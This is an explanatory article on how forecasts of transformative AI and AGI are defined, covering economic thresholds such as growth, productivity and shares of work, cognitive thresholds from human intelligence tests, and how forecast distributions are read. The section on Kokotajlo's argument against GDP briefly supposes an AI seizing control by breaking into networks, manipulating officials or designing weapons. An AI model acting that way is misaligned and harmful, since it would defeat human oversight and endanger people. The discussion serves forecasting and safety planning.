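# Economic and cognitive thresholds for transformative AI, and how forecasts of human-level AI change

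## What forecasters of advanced AI are trying to date

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or of effect on the world, well beyond today's. Researchers, companies and public forecasting sites publish them, usually as a single year. These forecasts define advanced AI in two broad ways. An economic threshold is a measured effect on output, growth or work, while a cognitive threshold is a level of ability compared with a human mind, whatever its effects. The term transformative AI leans towards the economic side. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the writer Holden Karnofsky uses it to mean AI with at least as large an impact as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, but usage varies. *Artificial General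 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in circulation, including one from OpenAI's charter that is based on economically valuable work.

Suppose a laboratory finishes an AI system called Scholar in 2031. It matches an educated adult on every mental test anyone can devise, but an hour of its work costs $20,000 in chips and electricity, so almost nobody runs it. Suppose another system, Clerk, goes on sale in 2029. Clerk can't learn from experience and loses a user's corrections by the next day, but it is cheap, and by 2033 firms use it for half of all office work. The date a forecaster gives for the arrival of advanced AI depends on which of these systems would count.

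On a cognitive threshold, the answer is 2031, and Clerk never counts. On an economic threshold of half of office work, the answer is 2033, and Scholar matters little until its price falls. Two forecasters who foresaw all of these facts would still publish different years if they used different thresholds. If the threshold were a doubling of the world's economic growth rate, perhaps neither year would be right. Nobody can agree or disagree with a forecast date until someone specifies the threshold.

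People do argue at cross purposes in this way. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia CEO says AI can now make real money*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had been achieved. The host had defined AGI as a system able to launch and run a company worth over a billion dollars, which is a test for Clerk, and Huang noted that the definition did not require the company to last. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to other claims that AGI is here, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to economic redefinitions of the term and require flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which is a test for Scholar. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society pointed out in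 *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition, test or threshold.

Vague terms can still be useful. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that the term "AGI" works well enough for rough planning from a distance but becomes less useful as AGI gets closer. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud and rope themselves together for it, but once they are in the first haze, they cannot say at which step they entered. Comparing the years that different people forecast requires a more precise term.

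### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has an event, a rule for deciding whether and when the event has happened, and a probability for each year. The forecasting site Metaculus shows how much work the rule can do. In an early wording of what it now calls its "weakly general AI" question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a single unified system had to do four things:

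- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human, of the kind that would win a prize called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a test of common-sense sentence interpretation;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploring all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

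If people disputed the result, the question's author and two AI experts he picked would vote. The date that counted was the first day somebody publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the judges ruled later.

This is clear, but it leaves out both Scholar's ability to master a profession and Clerk's share of office work. Sarma and colleagues suspect that checkable criteria generally narrow the target and so make the dates on forecasting platforms earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. A commenter on Ord's essay complained that his threshold (roughly, AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress) was impossible to measure. Ord conceded that it was vague, but replied that a precise rule such as "able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs" makes the whole forecast depend on the last 1%, which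 might include jobs that we reserve for humans for reasons of legal responsibility. Forecasters seem to have to choose between dating something measurable and dating something that matters, and they must argue for the link between the two.

Company predictions often come with no rule for judging whether they came true. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this testable by interpreting it to mean systems that could run AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as people would, and could do nearly all the remote work in most scientific fields and most white-collar jobs. If AI systems obviously could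 not do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be clearly false. The author also had to guess the probability Anthropic had in mind. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but other company statements sounded weaker, so he settled on about 50%. His own estimate, in late 2025, was about 6%. Because both numbers refer to the same event and deadline, the gap between them is a real disagreement about AI, though a single miss on a 50% forecast would prove little.

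A forecast over years is easiest to handle as a running total, F(t), the probability that the event happens by the end of year t. The chance that it happens in one particular year is F(t) − F(t − 1). The median date is the year by which F reaches 50%. The tails are the probabilities of very early and very late dates, and the late tail, 1 − F(t) for some distant t, includes the chance that the event never happens. In a 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the community put 25% on dates before the end of December 2025, had its median in May 2027, and put 25% on dates after May 2030, including 1.5% after 2200. The quarter of probability just before the median spans 16 months, while the quarter just after it spans three years. Most AI forecasts are skewed this way, with a long late tail.

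Because such forecasts are skewed, any single date can mislead. The post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out that the mean date is infinite or undefined for anyone who gives some probability to "never", and suggests that most people probably mean the median. A reader replied that he usually thinks of the mode, the single most likely year, which is earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version that Ord reproduces, the mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

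Even a properly labelled median leaves out much of a forecast. Suppose two forecasters, Ines and Tom, predict the same event under the same rule at the end of 2026. Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods suffice. If they do, she puts 80% on the event happening within the next five years and 20% on the nine years after that. If they don't, she expects it no earlier than 2041. Tom expects steady progress over a long period.

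| Probability of arrival | 2027–2031 | 2032–2040 | 2041–2060 | After 2060 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Tom | 5% | 45% | 40% | 10% |

Ines and Tom both reach 50% at the end of 2040, so both would tell a journalist "2040". But Ines gives a 40% chance that AI arrives in the next five years, while Tom gives 5%. A five-year project that is worthless if AI arrives before it is finished would therefore keep 60% of its expected value on her view and 95% on his.

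Ines and Tom also respond differently to the same news, though both start with a median of 2040. Suppose five years pass, to the end of 2031, without the event they are forecasting. Ines has 60 points of probability left, and half of that is 30. She assigns 10 points to the years through 2040 and 20 more to the years through 2060, so her median moves twenty years later. Tom has 95 points left and needs 47.5. If each block of probability is spread evenly over its years, he reaches that early in 2042, so his median moves by just over a year.

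### Feasible, built, in use

Forecasts of "when we get" an ability can also be ambiguous, because the phrase may refer to the year the ability becomes technically feasible, the year a system that has it exists, or the year people widely use it.

Some influential models estimate when something will become feasible, which may not be when transformative AI arrives. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates when the computation needed to train transformative AI will be attainable. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, Cotra herself considers the model's probability too high for 2030, about right for 2050 and too low for 2100 as a forecast of transformative AI. The 2030 figure is presumably too high because developers would still have to work out how to use the computation, and the 2100 figure too low because other routes to transformative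 AI may open by then. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, also asks about feasibility. It defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point at which, for every occupation, machines *could be built* that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which shows how easily even specialists confuse the two dates.

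Other forecasts assume that nobody slows development. For example, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, stated in its second-quarter update for 2026 that its dates are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its supplementary materials had earlier implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some authors had assumed they did not. To predict what will actually happen, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a forecast gives 40% by 2030 with no slowdown, and the reader sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes the event past 2030, the unconditional figure is 0.7 × 40%, or 28%.

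The first system with a given ability will probably run inside the company that made it, as Sarma and colleagues note. Outsiders may not know it exists, and laboratory tests may not settle whether it has the ability. Under the Metaculus rule, such a system would have no date until somebody described it in public. Redwood Research foresees the same difficulty with the July 2027 deadline, since outsiders may be late to learn who was right if companies do not release their strongest models quickly.

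Wide use can lag by much more. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households after it becomes available, was slow for electricity in American factories. The economic histories that Sarma and colleagues cite put sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. But using a chatbot is a much lower threshold than reorganising a factory around a new source of power, so the two figures do not really measure the same thing. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) predicts that AGI, which it defines as a possibly radical technology that could arrive at any moment, may not transform much at first, because nobody will deploy it everywhere at once and supply chains and infrastructure will still set limits. A computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045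 may therefore both be right, if the computer scientist is dating the first system and the economist its effect on jobs.

### How developers train and test AI systems

Scholar's price and Clerk's forgetfulness both have counterparts in present systems. A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths, the weights, are adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers have the network predict each next fragment of huge quantities of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after errors to improve later predictions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe pre-training runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples, and with rewards for answers that people prefer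 or that a checker can verify, as in mathematics and programming. Ordinary use afterwards does not change the weights, so present models share Clerk's defect. To update a deployed model, developers train it further or connect it to an outside store of recent facts.

Developers also spend computation each time someone uses a model. Many recent systems write out intermediate steps before answering, and Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent improvement to post-training and to this extra computation during use. An ability can therefore first appear at a high price per answer, which may or may not fall later.

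Forecasters measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. As a rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes about six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chip speeds are given in FLOP per *second*, and readers of comparisons between computers and brains need to distinguish this rate from a total number of FLOP.

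A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which makes systems comparable. Test scores tend to overstate how useful a system is on messier real work, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap". Scores also depend on the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the test organisers' standard connecting software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. A cognitive threshold based on benchmarks therefore has to specify the test setup as well.

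### How economists measure output and productivity

Economic thresholds are based on national accounts. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting. For example, the price of a loaf of bread already covers the flour the baker bought, so the flour isn't added separately. Gross world product (GWP) is the same total for the whole world. Forecasters usually care about GWP growth after inflation, and changes in the rate that look small have large effects over time. Raising growth from 3% to 30% a year cuts the time output takes to double from about 23 years to under three.

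Output can grow because people work more hours or because firms install more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains after subtracting both. If capital earns a share *a* of national income, then

TFP growth = output growth − *a* × capital growth − (1 − *a*) × labour growth.

If output grows at 3%, capital at 4% and labour at 1%, and the capital share is one third, total factor productivity (TFP) growth is 3 − 4/3 − 2/3, or 1%. Economists treat this remainder as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation, though it also includes any errors in the other terms.

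These measures track AI's usefulness only loosely. A new data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, before any model has done useful work there. A free chatbot answer adds almost nothing to GDP directly, even if it saves the user many hours.

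## Defining advanced AI by its effect on the economy

Most economic thresholds for transformative AI are based on a definition that contains no growth figure. Karnofsky (2016) gave it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which explained what kind of AI the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) had in mind when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. His short definition compares the effect of such AI to that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought this left a lot to individual judgement, so he added a longer definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways.

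One way for AI systems to qualify is to be able to perform every necessary function of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky specifies unaided research to distinguish these systems from the AI of 2016. They don't have to work alone in practice, and he expects that human colleagues might speed them up. The clause sets no limit on price, so Scholar could qualify even at $20,000 an hour if it designed, say, a cheap fusion reactor that later transformed the world economy. But nobody could be sure that Scholar qualified when it finished the design, because people would credit the reactor only much later.

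AI also qualifies if it can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its total wages. An AI can meet the wage threshold without meeting the jobs threshold. In a world of 100 workers, for example, 30 might work in offices for $50,000 a year and 70 on farms, building sites and shop floors for $10,000. An AI that could do all the office work would qualify because it would cover 68% of the wages, though only 30% of the jobs. An AI that could do only half the office work would cover 34% of the wages and would not qualify.

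The last way is for a technology built on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to become the main driver of the transition. This clause is hardly economic in the narrow sense. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Transformative AI* likewise includes effects on state power and international security.

Two of the definition's three clauses depend partly or wholly on what AI *could* do, although people usually describe the definition as being about effects. Karnofsky concedes that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, but he thinks AI that met the longer one would quite likely meet the shorter one.

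He had practical reasons for defining advanced AI by its effects. A grant-maker judges a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply, which it can do without settling whether machines will have consciousness or emotions. A definition based on matching human abilities would also exclude some of the cases that worried him. An AI might lack many abilities that any adult has, yet read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. The broader definition also supported his forecast that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He said an important reason for this view was that many paths led to transformative AI, not all of which required replicating most of what human brains do.

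### How large a transformation

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still vague, and people use "transformative" for much smaller changes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to sort out the usage by asking what past technological transformations had in common. Their answer is practically irreversible change, meaning change that no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources available to it. An attempt to get rid of electricity now, for example, would probably kill enormous numbers of people. Transformations then differ in breadth (how many parts of life they reach) and in extremity (how large the change is for its time). This gives three levels:

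| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | One domain, such as warfare or education, irreversibly | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, plus a radical change in measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

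Their middle level, transformative AI, has the same name as Karnofsky's concept but is a lower bar. Karnofsky's term corresponds to their *radically* transformative AI, and a reader who confuses the two will mistake a forecast of something like electricity for one of something like the industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy evidently encountered this confusion too. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* is a short note written only to stress that the organisation meant a far larger change than what others call a "4th industrial revolution".

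Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels by *potential* impact, because nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will do. They also point out that no single invention clearly produced a top-level change. Historians dispute how much the steam engine did by itself, and the industrial revolution seems to have come from a cluster of technologies interacting with social conditions. If AI, robotics and cheap energy together transformed the economy, anyone applying Karnofsky's definition would first have to decide which was the main driver. The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead to a broader transformation, and a radical transformation could come without a milder one beforehand as a warning.

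### Growth and productivity thresholds

Turning a historical comparison into a growth threshold requires specifying how fast the change must happen, which Karnofsky's wording does not do. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, notes that living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since the industrial revolution. Over 200 years, that is about 1.5% a year. A second transformation of the same size would hardly show up as an acceleration at that pace, but at 30% a year it would take just over 11 years.

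*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity (TFP) growth by at least 3 to 5 times the historical averages, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If this means a multiple of the old rate, and the old rate was 1% a year, the threshold is between 3% and 5% a year. Output would grow faster than TFP because firms invest part of what they gain. If capital earns a third of income and grows as fast as output, and the workforce is constant, output growth is TFP growth divided by two thirds, or 4.5% to 7.5% a year. China's economy grew faster than that, on average, for three decades after 1978, partly by adopting methods that richer countries already had. No country at the technological frontier has kept up such a pace, but the threshold for output growth is still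 far below the other growth thresholds in use.

TFP growth can also miss growth caused by AI, because it excludes the contribution of capital, and RAND counts software and infrastructure among the capital that makes workers more productive. Suppose that machines did all the work, that capital therefore earned all the income, and that the stock of data centres and robots grew by 20% a year. Output could also grow by 20% a year, doubling about every four years, but TFP growth would be 20 − 20, or zero. A TFP threshold therefore works better when AI improves methods than when growth comes from adding more AI workers.

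Other thresholds measure output directly. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model estimates when the computation needed for transformative AI will be available, defines it as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) quotes this as what seemed to be the standard definition by then. A common alternative is a fixed growth rate of 30% a year. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's agenda, describes that rate as roughly ten times the average of the industrial age.

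At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Annual growth | Years to double | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 1.2 times |
| 4.5% | 15.7 | 1.6 times |
| 7.5% | 9.6 | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times |

A tenfold acceleration in growth means 20% a year if the starting rate is 2%, and 30% if it is 3%, so the definition has to state the baseline. The baseline's effect on forecast dates depends on how quickly growth speeds up. If world growth started at 3% and the rate doubled every five years, it would pass 20% after about 14 years and 30% after about 17. If growth levelled off at 25%, it would pass the 20% threshold but never reach 30%.

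Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, uses doubling times to describe takeoff, the transition from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms the world. As Kokotajlo reports it, takeoff is slow on Christiano's proxy if gross world product completes a four-year doubling before it begins its first one-year doubling. These doublings correspond to annual growth of about 19% and 100%, respectively.

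Some economists use the term "transformative AI" for something close to a cognitive threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines it as a set of algorithms that let machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, with growth of 20–30% a year as a possible result. Korinek uses the term for AI that masters all human cognitive work. In the transformative scenarios he simulated with Donghyun Suh, output grows more than tenfold over 20 years while wages collapse. Tenfold growth over that period averages only about 12% a year. Annual growth may or may not pass 30% towards the end.

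### Shares of work and sums of profit

A forecaster can ask how much paid work AI does instead of using national accounts. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model, starts from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. His report for Open Philanthropy reserves the term AGI for AI that could readily perform about 100% of these tasks. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as training AI that meets the 20% threshold. Forecasters who choose different percentages could therefore be describing very different systems.

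These definitions depend on the reference year. The investor Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the set of human tasks changes as machines take some of them over. We have probably already automated more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800. If the list of tasks is updated every year, AI can keep taking over work without ever reaching 80%, because people move to the remaining tasks.

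Measuring AI's share at current prices causes a similar problem. In the world of 100 workers above, suppose AI takes over all the office work and charges 1% of the old wages. Employers now pay $15,000 a year for AI and $700,000 for people, so AI's share of that spending is 2%. At the old wages, it would be 68%. Karnofsky and Davidson both avoid this problem by fixing the tasks and their weights in a base year, but their thresholds become less informative about the economy as that year recedes.

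Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "economic Turing test" in which an employer takes on an agent for one or three months and then decides whether to hire it, without knowing whether it is a person or a machine. Mann counts AI as transformative if machines would pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. The trial is long enough to expose Clerk's defects. Clerk might get through the first day of a job, but it would lose every correction overnight, and an employer would notice by the second week. Firms that know Clerk is a machine may still buy it, because it is cheap and they can organise the work around those defects. Clerk could therefore do half the country's office work and still fail Mann's test for every office job.

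Profit is easier to observe. Mustafa Suleyman, another AI entrepreneur, has suggested testing whether an AI system can turn a small stake into $1 million within a set time. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, then its main investor, had a binding agreement to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to. Under new terms the companies announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

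A profit figure makes sense as a contract term, because the parties were dividing money and needed a condition their accountants could apply, but it is a poor measure of transformation. $100 billion is less than 0.1% of one year's gross world product, and Apple earned almost exactly that much in its 2022 financial year, largely by selling phones. Profits also depend on competition. If five companies sold equally good AI at close to cost, most of the benefit would go to their customers and perhaps none of the five would reach the figure, whereas a monopolist could reach it with a weaker product.

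### Cases that the measures get wrong

Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz on what current GDP statistics leave out besides free chatbot answers, such as quality improvements in personalised services. Measured output can even fall when a service improves. If a family replaces a $3,000-a-year tutor with a better, free AI tutor, the child learns more, but the tutoring part of GDP falls by $3,000. The family will probably spend the money on something else, so total GDP need not fall, but it won't include the improvement in teaching.

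Some of the missing output may appear later. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms first spend heavily on reorganising, retraining and new procedures. Statisticians mostly do not count what this work creates as investment, so measured productivity is too low, and the gains appear only once the changes begin to raise output. A threshold based on growth would therefore date AI's arrival after the economy had begun to change.

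Growth can also pass a threshold without AI. If a war destroys 40% of a country's output and the country recovers in two years, its economy grows by about 29% in each of them. A worldwide disaster could do the same to GWP, and the recovery would then nearly meet a rule that counts any year of 30% growth as transformative AI. A rule can exclude such cases by counting only growth above the previous peak, or by requiring that AI caused the acceleration, as Cotra's does. The first condition is easy to apply, but the second brings back expert judgement, since economists would have to estimate how fast the world would have grown without AI.

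Laws can prevent a capable AI system from showing up in economic statistics. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will stop AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine, in which case the world could have very powerful AI tools without everyone getting rich. Governments have already blocked access to powerful models. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government in 2026 ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled them for everyone.

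Cotra's proviso about profitable use seems designed for cases like these, but it isn't clear whether illegal uses count as profitable. If they do, a banned system can be transformative while growth stays at 3%. Economists would then have to model what would happen if the system were legal, because growth statistics couldn't show whether it met the threshold. If illegal uses don't count, a new government could make the same software transformative by lifting the ban.

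### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks GDP growth is overrated as a metric for AI timelines because AI might take over the world before growth accelerates. He thinks planners most need to know when it becomes too late to prevent a takeover, and an economic threshold could be reached only after that point. This objection would hold even if statisticians recorded every benefit of AI in the year it arose.

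An AI system might try to take control by breaking into computer networks, manipulating officials or designing weapons, and none of these requires the world's output to rise first. Growth of 30% a year, on the other hand, requires power stations, factories, permits and millions of firms that change how they work. A company might also keep its best systems for its own research instead of selling them, which would delay their effects on the economy. Planners who waited for a rise in gross world product (GWP) could therefore notice the danger late.

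Kokotajlo makes a related objection to extrapolating economic growth. When David Roodman projected his model of long-run gross world product forward, output reached infinity in a median year of 2047. Kokotajlo calculates that this would put transformative AI at a median of 2037, but adds that Roodman would probably agree that nobody should use the projection to forecast AI. The 2037 date is derived from past output and uses no information about what AI systems can do.

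Whether economic growth would give a warning depends largely on what happens to the systems that come just before the dangerous ones. If companies sell those earlier systems widely, and customers can use them without reorganizing their operations, output should accelerate first. In Christiano's account of slow takeoff, the warning would be the four-year doubling of output. If the earlier systems stay inside laboratories, spread slowly, or are much weaker than their successors, there may be no warning. Kokotajlo presents his own view as strong but lightly held, and growth statistics cannot settle in advance whether a warning will come.

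One advantage of GDP over a point of no return is that outsiders can check it. Statistical offices publish the figures on a schedule, use documented methods, and have no stake in whether AI has arrived. Developers can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, but they can't raise GDP figures that way. People who disagree about AI can bet on GWP growth in 2035 and expect to agree on who won. They could argue for years over whether humanity lost control in 2033, and if it did, they might not survive to settle the bet.

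This is a good reason to use GDP to score forecasts, but a weaker reason to wait for GDP to change before acting. The economists who favour productivity thresholds don't seem to want anyone to wait. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) announced a statement calling for urgent preparation for the effects of much more powerful AI. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, and a group including sixteen Nobel laureates released it.

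In a comment under his post, Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth will presumably accelerate in a few places before it does so worldwide. He thought most of his points applied to national figures as well. National figures are easier to distort, however. Ireland reported growth of 26% for 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets onto their Irish books. Such transfers largely cancel out in the world total, so a forecaster who uses national figures to get an earlier signal has to check that the growth isn't just an accounting effect.

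## Defining advanced AI by adult-level cognitive ability

GDP figures reflect AI only after firms have put it to use, so judging a system such as Scholar on the day its developers finish it requires testing the system itself against a human standard. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed one. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means depth. Its 33 authors include Erik Brynjolfsson, who also helped propose the productivity threshold for transformative AI, but they leave economic effects to other work and say that their score does not directly predict automation.

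### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

To make "well-educated adult" testable, Hendrycks and colleagues take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most of the major intelligence tests given to individuals. Psychologists arrived at the theory by giving people many different tests and looking at which scores rise and fall together. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that nearly all of them do to some extent, and he proposed a single general factor, *g*, to account for it. One such factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which applies the same kind of analysis to AI.

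The rest of the variation falls into clusters. Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with speed at comparing shapes. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version of CHC theory with the general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten abilities from the middle layer. They leave out touch and bodily movement because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They count storing and retrieving memories as two separate abilities, which older versions of the theory combined. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 points is AGI.

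| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list just read | 2 | 4 |
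| Long-term memory storage | Recalling last week's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, following a beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting, reading and copying quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores are for older models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two, and nobody seems to have published scores for any model released in 2026. Current systems probably no longer have at least one of GPT-5's weaknesses. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves working out an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues link this ability to the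 ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, on which GPT-6 Astra has since done well. But they use a different test of adaptation, so the newer result can't be converted into points.

### How a system earns its points

The definition consists of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition usable after a benchmark becomes too easy, but it also means two graders can give the same system different scores.

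Many of the points have a numerical threshold. A system earns both points for science if it would get the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. On Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker infers the missing piece of a pattern, a system gets one point for reaching the 50th percentile of human scores and two for reaching the 90th. Testers run the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a system without internet search must invent answers at a rate below 5% on a test of short factual questions.

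The memory tests are more elaborate. A tester might show the system a 3,000-word story, tell it a phone number, or teach it a procedure for cleaning up a certain type of spreadsheet. After it has had 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, the tester opens a new session with search turned off and checks what the system remembers. The session must be new because a language model can look back at anything earlier in the same session, which would only show working memory. One test is whether the system still follows a user's stylistic preferences a week later without a reminder. Clerk, which loses corrections overnight, would fail this test. GPT-5 also failed it, earning no points for any kind of memory storage.

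Hendrycks and colleagues give every ability the same weight, though they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. A psychologist might give on-the-spot reasoning extra weight because it predicts people's results on other tests particularly well. Hendrycks and colleagues don't do this because they don't know whether the same is true for AI.

### One number from ten

GPT-5's total score of 57% is the unweighted mean of its scores on ten abilities, which are 90%, 100%, 100%, 70%, 40%, 0%, 40%, 40%, 60% and 30%. A high score on any ability can therefore offset a low score on any other. GPT-5 would still score 57% if it stored memories perfectly and knew no mathematics.

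A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root of the product, so a single zero makes the result zero, whatever the other scores are. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0% on this measure. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 10%, its plain average would rise by one point, to 58%, while its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing between the two. The plain and geometric means belong to one family,

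M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p),

where the *s* are the ten scores and *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Setting *p* to 1 gives the plain average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. At *p* = ½, for example, the calculation is to take the square root of each score, average the roots and square the result, which gives GPT-5 49%. Fourati's measure is the average of M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. It comes to 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, against plain averages in that paper of 27% and 58% (one point above the published total for GPT-5).

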